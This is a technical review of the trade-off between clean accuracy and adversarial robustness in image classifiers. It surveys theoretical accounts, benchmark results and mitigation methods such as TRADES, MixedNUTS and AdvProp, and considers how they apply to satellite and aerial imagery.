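A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets the results in the bottom row. Robustness in this task therefore requires giving up at most about five points of accuracy, but a classifier that keeps those points loses nearly all its robustness. More training data does not help, because the limit holds even for a classifier built from the exact data distribution.

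Real images don't divide so neatly into strong and weak features, but Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowers clean accuracy more as the budget grows. Their standard model had 92.20% clean accuracy, and models adversarially trained at budgets of 2, 4 and 8 levels had 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%. This fits their explanation, because a larger budget lets the attacker reverse more features, but it also fits the rival explanations.

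### Boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Natural error is the share of clean images that the model mislabels. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary, where its label changes. In the invented test of 1,000 images above, the standard model has 6% natural error and 86% boundary error, and the hardened model has 9% and 35%.

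This split holds for any classifier, so it does not show that the two errors conflict. Zhang and colleagues showed a conflict with an example in which the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1 and the correct label alternates in stripes as wide as the attack budget. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has an error of 50% with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

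Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the network's output probabilities. The first term compares them with the true label. The second penalises the difference between the output for the clean image and the output for $x'$, the altered image that changes the output most. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, controls the strength of this penalty. When $\beta$ is zero, TRADES is ordinary training. A very large $\beta$ favours a network that gives the same output for every image, like the constant classifier in the striped example.

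These are their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8 levels and under a 20-step PGD attack:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

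### Classes further apart than the budget

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images don't resemble these artificial tasks. They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. Attacks with a budget below $r$ then can't turn an example of one class into an example of another. They measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between differently labelled training images in four datasets, here converted to pixel levels:

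| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26 | 188 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8 | 24 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs, mostly of animals) | 1.3 | 46 |

All four distances are more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues proved that, in that case, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. This classifier measures how far an image is from the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. If the classes are at least 54 levels apart, a clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 54 from any other. An attacker with 8 levels can raise the first distance to at most 8 and lower the others to no less than 46, so the label does not change.

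In Tsipras and colleagues' task, by contrast, the classes overlap, and the attack size is at least twice the mean of the weak features. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness does not inherently reduce accuracy on real images.

The proof shows only that such a classifier exists. Building it would require every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a few. The separation test is also easy to pass, because two nearly identical pictures are 54 levels apart under the $\ell_\infty$ norm if a single pixel value differs by 54 levels.

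Yang and colleagues' experiments show how hard the learning problem is. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network with 99.84% clean accuracy on its training images and 83.51% on test images. Under attack, these figures fell to about 93% and 43.51%. The network was accurate and robust on images it had seen, but much of this did not carry over to new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES model from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The standard model with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, still 2.6 points higher than the TRADES model. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

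### Too few training images

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfect robust classifier exists and every altered image has the right label. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show how this happens in a linear model with three weights in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*.

Suppose the first two true weights are 1 and 0. The only training example, [0, 0, 1], determines the third weight but gives no information about the other two. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. Adding a second, correctly labelled example, [1, 1, 0], requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 each. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further from it. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the average squared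 error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. The problem disappears when there is enough data to determine every weight.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, especially on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when images were few and reduced it only as more were added. Raghunathan and colleagues discuss a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, for small changes to the input, the drop first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. Both findings could therefore be right, with Tsipras and colleagues observing the growth and Raghunathan and colleagues the decline. For changes large enough to alter the true answer, the drop persists even with unlimited data.

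If data is the problem, unlabelled images may help. In robust self-training, the developer first trains a standard model, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled images, and then trains a robust model on all the images. For linear models without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this never increases clean error. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, at a budget of 8 levels:

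| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The accuracy loss from adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, with each hardened model measured against the standard model trained on the same images. This is good evidence that lack of data causes part of the loss, though not necessarily all of it. Robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts did not reduce clean accuracy, which rose slightly from 94.6% to 95.0%, while robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. That is encouraging for overhead images, which have no fixed orientation.

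With very little data, adversarial training can even reduce robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found this on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker covered part of each image with a 2 × 2 black mask. The mask removes information about the class, so training on masked images weakens the useful signal and the network relies more on chance patterns that separate its few examples. A patch that covers the main object in an overhead tile also removes information about the class, so developers with small datasets should check for this effect.

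### Redefining robustness

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the training objective. Adversarial training pushes the network to give the same output probabilities for every allowed version of an image. But the correct probabilities may differ slightly between versions. Suppose 70% of annotators would label a tile at the edge of a wood "forest" and 30% "pasture". For a slightly altered tile, the right split might be 60 to 40. Pang and colleagues compare the usual robust error with their alternative, SCORE:

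$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(p_d(y|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big] \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(p_d(y|x') \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_d$ is the true probability of each label, $p_\theta$ is the network's output, and KL measures how much they differ. SCORE compares the network's output for an altered image with the true probabilities for that image. A network that always gives the true probabilities has zero error under SCORE but usually not under the older definition. Training with the older definition can therefore move the network away from those probabilities.

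Developers don't know the true probabilities, so they can't compute SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues proved that if KL is replaced by a true distance measure, SCORE and the usual error differ by at most a constant, $C$, which measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Lowering the usual error below $C$ makes the network's predictions smoother than the true probabilities, and SCORE starts to rise.

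In practice, replacing KL divergence with squared error and limiting the loss raised the clean accuracy of an 18-layer TRADES model on CIFAR-10 from 81.47% to 83.75%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. Bunzel reports 93.02% for a standard network of this type, so the model's clean accuracy was still about nine points lower.

Evaluators can measure robust accuracy as before under the redefinition, because Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label stays the same within the budget. Without that assumption, real failures could count as correct under SCORE. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, reversing the weak features makes the wrong label more probable given the altered input, so a classifier that chose the wrong label would be scored as correct. An operator looking for an airport would still get the wrong answer. Pang and colleagues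 also accept that robustness can still reduce accuracy when data is limited.

### Where the premises differ

| Account | Can a classifier be both accurate and robust? | Source of the cost | Effect of unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues' stripes | No, because the attack can make one class look like another | The task itself | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, because the classes are far enough apart | Training methods that generalise poorly | Not settled by their proof |
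| Raghunathan and colleagues | Yes, because allowed changes never alter the right answer | Too few examples | Cost disappears |
| Pang and colleagues | Yes, under their definition | An objective that smooths too much, and too few examples | Cost disappears under their objective |

These results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. For small changes to everyday photographs, the evidence favours data and training as explanations for the accuracy loss. The measured classes are far apart, and extra images reduced the loss, though none of these methods eliminated it at 8 levels. Tsipras and colleagues also point out that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may owe their high accuracy to features that an attacker can reverse, so robust training would still lower their accuracy.

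### What to measure on overhead images

None of Yang and colleagues' four datasets consists of overhead images, and there seem to be no published equivalents of their measurements for the common overhead datasets. EuroSAT has about 364 million pairs of tiles, few enough to compare exhaustively. Most differently labelled pairs would probably be far enough apart, since two tiles need to differ sufficiently in only one of their 12,288 colour values. Smooth, dark tiles of water or forest are the most likely exceptions.

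Label errors could also determine the result. Yang and colleagues had to remove three of SVHN's 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, to get the distance in the table. Overhead tiles that straddle two kinds of land use are prone to similar conflicts. Having several people label the same tiles would show how often this happens and roughly how uncertain the true labels are.

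The existing evidence is mostly about classes that look alike. Helber and colleagues divided EuroSAT's farmland into annual crops, permanent crops and pasture. *Improving Remote Sensing Classification using Topological Data Analysis and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes that several EuroSAT classes look very similar to an untrained eye, and *Reconstruction Guided Few-shot Network For Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) describes strong similarity between classes in PatternNet. *DeepSat* (2015) measured class separation on satellite images by comparing the distance between class averages with the spread around them. That comparison can't show whether a few tiles from different classes are nearly identical, which is what matters here.

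A better measure is the optimal transport distance, the least movement needed to turn the examples of one class into those of another. *It Is All About Data* (2023) reviews work that uses this distance to calculate a minimum robust error for any classifier. Yang and colleagues report that this minimum is zero for standard image datasets at the usual perturbation sizes. A minimum well above zero for an overhead dataset would support the view that robustness must reduce accuracy.

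Confusion under attack is weaker evidence that classes look alike. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, found that attacked overhead images tend to receive the labels of a few classes whose internal representations in the network are similar, but these classes can look different to a person. In one example, the network classified an altered image of an airplane as "beach" with 99.87% confidence.

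A more direct test would be to merge look-alike classes, such as UC Merced's dense, medium and sparse residential areas, and retrain both the standard and the hardened model. If most of the accuracy gap between them disappeared, the gap came from fine distinctions that the hardened model could no longer make.

Developers could test the data explanation by repeating robust training on increasing shares of a dataset and plotting the loss in accuracy. Overhead image datasets are small. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) lists 100 images per class for UC Merced and 220 to 420 for AID, while CIFAR-10 has 6,000. If lack of data is the main cause of the loss, robust self-training should work well here, because unlabelled satellite images are plentiful.

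Patches need a different measure of distance, based on the area changed. Many RESISC45 classes depend on one central object, such as a bridge, and a patch over that object may remove the only evidence for the label, so some loss of robustness to patches is probably unavoidable there. EuroSAT classes depend more on texture across the whole tile, and a patch leaves most of that intact. But a small change to every pixel could alter the texture everywhere, much as the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' task reverses the weak features.

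## The accuracy cost across 186 published robust models

RobustBench, the public ranking of hardened image classifiers, lists each model's clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of a comparable standard model. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* adds that comparison for 186 adversarially trained models published between 2018 and 2024. All of them classify everyday photographs, so the results are only a rough guide to how much accuracy hardening would lose on overhead images.

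### Four test settings, several baselines

The models fall into four groups. Two groups use CIFAR-10, one with attacks limited by the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the other with attacks limited by the $\ell_2$ norm. The third uses CIFAR-100, which has equally small photographs but 100 classes instead of 10, and the fourth uses ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Robust accuracy is the AutoAttack score from the ranking.

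Bunzel compared each hardened model with a standard model of the same architecture or, failing that, a similar one. Other baselines came from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. They included the best and the median standard model for each dataset and the best one available when the hardened model appeared.

| Test setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean cost, matched architecture | Mean cost, best standard model |
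|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8 levels | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8 levels | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4 levels | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

Comparing a hardened model with a standard model of matched architecture estimates the accuracy loss from hardening alone. The gap to the best standard model also includes any loss from using an older or weaker network, but it is the relevant figure for someone who would otherwise deploy the best available classifier. The choice between the best and the median standard model matters most on ImageNet, where the average hardened model is 17.9 points below the best and 9.5 below the median. Matching models by year changes little, because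 the CIFAR-10 record has stood at 99.5% since 2020.

The budgets explain some of the differences between rows. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, moves each value by only about 2.3 levels, so it makes sense that accuracy drops least there. The ImageNet budget is half the $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR. At the CIFAR budget of 8 levels, *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a 16.8-point drop in accuracy for an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

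The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's list has 78.8% clean accuracy, 12.2 points below the best standard model, and 62.1% robust accuracy. Attacks therefore succeed on about 21% of the images it would otherwise label correctly.

The averages include many early models, so a good recent model loses less accuracy than the average. Croce and colleagues list several versions of WideResNet-28-10, a common network for CIFAR-10 that reaches about 96.0% with standard training. A 2019 version had 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, and a 2023 version had 92.44% and 67.31%. The loss in clean accuracy fell from 6.3 points to 3.6, while robust accuracy rose by almost 8 points. This supports the view that limited data and imperfect training cause much of the loss.

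### Problems with the baselines

For 94 of the 186 models, all in the CIFAR groups, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related network instead. With exact matches only, the mean accuracy cost on CIFAR-10 is 7.9 points under $\ell_\infty$ and 4.0 under $\ell_2$. On CIFAR-100 it is 14.0 points, based on only ten models.

At least one of the substitutes on CIFAR-100 looks wrong. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the figure Bunzel gives for the substitute network on CIFAR-10. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 is much lower, at 80.75% for a WideResNet-28-10. Bunzel seems to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy for a CIFAR-100 model, and possibly for others with the same architecture. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high, and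 14 points is a safer estimate.

Other choices make the accuracy loss look too small. About a quarter of the models in the two CIFAR $\ell_\infty$ groups were trained on extra data, which their matched baselines may not have had. Extra images also improved Raghunathan and colleagues' standard model, so a baseline trained on the same data would be more accurate. For ImageNet, Bunzel used standard models trained with an older recipe, although better-trained versions exist.

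Several figure captions also contradict the tables. In one, Bunzel writes that no CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the mean in the table is 87.5%. Another caption gives an ImageNet baseline of 93.58%, higher than the 91.0% in the table for the best standard model. The tables are the better source because they are consistent with the individual models' published scores.

### Newer entries

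In a February 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ table, the 50 most robust models all date from 2024 or earlier. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) still used models from RobustBench and a similar collection, ARES, as examples of the state of the art. Better models may exist that nobody has submitted to RobustBench.

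The 2026 copy does change the top of the CIFAR-10 list. Bunzel's top model uses MeanSparse, a step added after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Bunzel reports 75.28% robust accuracy for it, but Croce and colleagues list 73.10%, which puts it behind a model with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues aim to report the best known estimate for each model, so the lower figure may come from a stronger attack than plain AutoAttack. The top ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.1% could be slightly too high for the same reason.

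### Methods that reduce the cost

Researchers have tried to recover clean accuracy by combining models, adding training images, and changing how the network handles attacked images. The table gives one result for each of four methods. The starting point is a hardened model in every row except AdvProp's, where it is a standard model.

| Method | Test | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after | Aim |
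|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 93.27% → 95.19% | 71.07% → 69.71% | Recover clean accuracy, keep robustness |
| Generated training images | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 85.29% → 93.25% | 57.14% → 70.69% | Robustness |
| AdvProp | ImageNet | 84.5% → 85.2% | Not reported | Clean accuracy only |
| SIP-AT | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 83.85% → 86.07% | 45.52% → 36.50% | Both |

### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

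Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, run a standard classifier and a robust one on the same image and combine their output probabilities:

$$f_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\, g_i(x) + \alpha\, h_i(x)$$

Here $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the probabilities that the standard and robust models give to class $i$, and $\alpha$ is the robust model's share, which must be at least one half. The method relies on robust models tending to have much higher confidence when their labels are correct than when they are wrong, even under attack. A standard model under attack often gives a wrong label almost full confidence, so its confidence doesn't indicate whether the label is correct. Bai and colleagues therefore discard the standard model's confidence and give its chosen class a probability of 1.

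Take an image of a river, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and invented probabilities:

| Situation | Standard model's label | Robust model: river, highway | Mixture: river, highway | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, robust model narrowly wrong | river | 0.42, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.30 | river |
| Attacked image, robust model confident | highway | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.54, 0.43 | river |
| Attacked image, robust model less confident | highway | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.52 | highway |

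The robust model always overrides the standard one if its top class leads the next by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, or 0.67 here. The last row shows the method's weakness. An attacker only has to reduce the robust model's lead below that threshold and no longer has to change its label.

To make such failures rarer, Bai and colleagues transform the robust model's scores before computing its probabilities. They standardise the scores, push low ones towards zero, and raise the rest to a power. This widens the top class's lead when it stands out and narrows it when two classes compete. They set the transformation's three adjustable numbers by searching 512 combinations, which takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. They choose the combination that gives the standard model the most chances to correct errors on clean images while keeping about 98.5% of the robust model's correct answers under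 attack, or 99% for ImageNet. Before the search, the developer has to attack the robust model once, which took between one and three hours for 1,000 images on a single graphics card.

Clean accuracy rose most on CIFAR-100, from 75.22% to 83.08%, while robust accuracy fell from 42.67% to 41.80%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from about 78.9% to 81.48%, and robust accuracy fell from about 59.6% to 58.50%. Bai and colleagues used versions of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture, so these robust accuracies are more credible than scores from an unmodified attack.

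Neither network needs retraining. An operator can shift the balance later by repeating the quick search with a different target, for instance to favour robustness when an attack seems likely. However, the operator must store and run a second network, which added at least 25% to the computation per image.

### Generated training images

Adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones, and training on more images narrows that gap. A developer who can't get more real images can generate some with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into pictures resembling its training set. The developer trains the diffusion model, generates many pictures, labels them by class, and runs adversarial training on the real and generated pictures together.

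Croce and colleagues' list shows the progress on one large network, WideResNet-70-16:

| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 and extra real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10 and images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

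Between the first row and the last, clean accuracy rose by 8 points and robust accuracy by almost 14. Measured against Bunzel's approximate baseline of 95.34% for this network, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 10 points to 2. The four models come from several papers that may differ in other training settings, so the generated images may not account for the whole gain. But a much smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, reached 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy with generated images. That is slightly better than WideResNet-70-16 without them, so the extra images raised accuracy more than a large increase in network size did. However, the generator has to be trained on real images, and a small dataset may not be enough to train it well.

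### Separate normalisation for attacked images

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer by their average and spread across a batch of training images. Attacked images produce different averages and spreads from clean ones. If a batch contains both, the layer rescales all of them by a combined average and spread that match neither kind.

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduces AdvProp, a training method that keeps two sets of normalisation statistics. At each step, the developer attacks a copy of a clean batch, then normalises the clean images with one set and the attacked images with the other. The two paths share the rest of the network, and the developer updates the weights using the sum of their losses. After training, the developer discards the set for attacked images, so the final network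 is no larger than a standard one.

The attacked images act as extra training data that prevents overfitting. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ordinary training on a mix of clean and attacked images reduced clean accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. AdvProp raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points for EfficientNet-B7, the larger network in the table of methods. It also made the networks more accurate on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs.

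AdvProp does not amount to a defence. Xie and colleagues report no robust accuracy for it, and later tests suggest it has little. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a 152-layer network with separate sets of batch-normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, and kept both sets for testing. The clean set gave 79.3% accuracy on clean images, and the other gave 38.3% under a targeted attack with a budget of 16 levels. But the operator doesn't know which set an incoming image needs. When Wang and colleagues used the clean set throughout, as AdvProp does, a smaller network had 69.71% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8 levels. Giving 90% of the weight to the set for attacked images raised robust accuracy to 6.27% but lowered clean accuracy to 57.08%.

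Wang and colleagues removed batch normalisation from a ResNet-50. The network reached 74.06% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points below the standard model, but its robust accuracy was 9.36% under a shortened version of AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8 levels. Ordinary adversarial training did worse on both measures, with 59.28% and 6.23%. Wang's network loses little clean accuracy, but it is a weak defence against perturbations of this size because it misclassifies about nine in ten attacked images.

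### Sparing the informative regions

Redgrave and Czajka start from the idea that adversarial training discards details that help on clean images, because an attacker can alter them. In SIP-AT, a person or another network first marks the informative pixels in each training image. The automatic version uses an adversarially trained network and marks the smallest set of pixels that accounts for at least half of the total gradient. During training, the developer computes the usual attack but sets the change to zero at every marked pixel, so the network can learn from fine detail there. In the final test, the attacker may change any pixel.

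The results vary with the network. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 74.39% with ordinary adversarial training to 82.34%, and its robust accuracy at 8 levels rose from 28.40% to 35.10%. The larger WideResNet in the table of methods gained 2 points of clean accuracy but lost 9 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy for the same type of network rose from 57.39% to 63.93%, but robust accuracy fell from 17.23% to 13.00%.

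The bird photographs are a harder test, with 200 species and only about 30 training images of each. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2 levels | Robust accuracy, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 34.63% | 22.19% | 4.59% |
| SIP-AT, automatic marking | 57.21% | 31.68% | 1.64% |
| SIP-AT, human outlines of the bird | 52.28% | 33.74% | 5.04% |
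| Friendly adversarial training | 53.19% | 35.26% | 5.60% |

Automatic marking kept the most clean accuracy, but it sometimes marked the background, such as a hummingbird feeder, which an attacker can alter too. Friendly adversarial training, an older method that trains on the mildest change that still causes an error, needs no outlines and beat the version of SIP-AT that uses human outlines in every column. SIP-AT is therefore mainly useful for improving clean accuracy, and it often reduces robustness to larger changes.

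### What carries over to overhead imagery

The same method of comparison works for overhead images, but the average accuracy losses do not carry over because they depend on the dataset. On the bird dataset, where classes look alike and images are few, ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 39 points. Most of the common overhead datasets have far fewer images per class than CIFAR-10, so their loss may be higher than its 7.6-point average, but scene types such as forest and harbour are easier to tell apart than bird species.

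Mixing is probably the easiest of the four methods to try, since it can use existing overhead classifiers. The developer should first check that the robust model is more confident when it is right. Look-alike classes are a likely weak point. If the robust model gives "dense residential" and "medium residential" similar scores, the standard model's output will determine the label, which helps on clean images but lets an attacker choose between the two. An attacker should find it much harder to get an airport labelled as forest, provided the robust model separates those classes by a wide margin.

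Using generated images would require a diffusion model that produces realistic overhead scenes in all the spectral bands the classifier uses. SIP-AT suits classes defined by one object, such as a tennis court, better than classes defined by texture. In a tile of forest or cropland, almost every pixel is informative, so protecting the informative pixels would leave little for the training attack to change. AdvProp could help prevent overfitting on small overhead datasets, but operators shouldn't count it as protection against attacks.

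A high ranking is also weak evidence of resistance to patches or bad weather. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, a standard model had 74.4% accuracy and three robust models had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helped on average across all the types of image degradation in the same image collection, but fog and haze are routine in satellite images.

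Robust models do not necessarily classify images as people do, either. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models matched an individual's choice about half the time, no better than guessing, while the other participants' majority choice matched it about 86% of the time. An image analyst therefore can't assume that the same images will be ambiguous to a hardened classifier and to a person.

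## Adversarial training on satellite and aerial benchmarks

Adversarial training uses the same method for overhead images as for everyday photographs, but researchers have published far fewer results for overhead images. RobustBench doesn't rank any overhead models, and the published experiments differ in dataset, network, attack and perturbation budget. A few training choices explain some of the differences in their results, and the effects of these choices are easiest to see in a single run.

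### One training run

RESISC45 has 700 overhead images in each of its 45 classes. Armory, a public test platform, uses 500 images per class for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, according to its *Scenarios* documentation. Its classifier is a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The developer replaces the last layer with one that has 45 outputs and continues training on the overhead images.

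In adversarial training, the developer takes four steps with every batch of images:

1. Rotate and flip the images at random.
2. Add a small random change to a copy of each image, then run PGD on the copy against the current weights, for example with ten steps of 2 levels.
3. Compute the loss on the clean images and on the attacked copies, and combine the two.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the combined loss.

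The rotation comes before the attack because an attack computed on the unrotated image would no longer match the network's gradients after rotation. Quarter-turn rotations suit overhead images particularly well because these images have no fixed "up". *Balanced Multi-Task Attention for Satellite Image Classification* uses them on EuroSAT for that reason.

Adversarial training can fail if the attack budget is applied in the wrong units. Before an image enters the network, the software usually subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, which for RESISC45 is about 0.18 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a developer applies a budget of 4/255 after this step, the original image can change by only about 0.8 levels instead of 4, so the network trains against an attack five times weaker than intended. If the test contains the same mistake, the model will also look far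 more robust than it is.

Each PGD step requires about as much computing as an ordinary training step. With ten attack steps and a loss on both the clean and attacked copies of each image, a batch takes about 12 times as long as in standard training.

*DARD* (2025) gives the usual formula for combining the two losses:

$$J(\theta) = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

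The weight $\alpha$, usually 0.5, is the share given to clean images. Suppose the network assigns "river" a probability of 0.90 on a clean river tile and 0.30 on the attacked copy. The two losses are 0.105 and 1.204, so an equal mix gives about 0.65, with 92% of it from the attacked copy. Even at $\alpha = 0.8$, the attacked copy would supply 74%. With an equal mix, attacked images therefore influence training more than clean ones until the network learns to resist them.

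The last decision is when to stop training. Training for too long can cause robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack (robust accuracy) keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. The developer can guard against this by attacking the validation images every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and keeping the weights with the highest robust accuracy. With 4,500 validation images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so smaller differences between epochs mean little.

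Choosing the best weights also requires a definition of "best". *FACTUAL* (2024), a study of radar images, recommends reporting clean and robust accuracy separately. Their average would be 65% both for a model with 90% clean and 40% robust accuracy and for one with 75% and 55%. A clearer rule is to set the largest acceptable drop in clean accuracy in advance, then choose the most robust weights within that limit.

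### How the settings move clean and robust accuracy

Adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy more, as Tsipras and colleagues found. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports the same for a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs. The network's clean test accuracy fell from 95.25% with standard training to 81.62% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, and its clean accuracy on the training images fell from 99.98% to 86.03%. The paper attributes this to adversarial training stopping the network from memorising odd or mislabelled images. Memorising an unusual training image can help a standard network label a similar test image correctly, so in an overhead dataset, rare forms of a class, such as a church with a flat roof, would probably be among the first images misclassified.

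The training attack needs enough steps to search the full range of allowed pixel changes. If the budget is 8 levels in either direction, ten steps of 2 levels can move a pixel value by 20 levels, more than the full 16-level range. Three such steps from the clean image can move it only 6 levels, so they never reach the limit. A single FGSM step needs the least computation, but the network may learn to resist that one pattern and still fail against PGD. Computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the gain in robust accuracy usually shrinks once the attack finds most of the damaging changes.

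Raising $\alpha$, the share of clean images, favours clean accuracy. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, observed that training only on attacked images might reduce clean accuracy. Their networks label every pixel of everyday photographs, so the effect could be larger or smaller for overhead scene classifiers.

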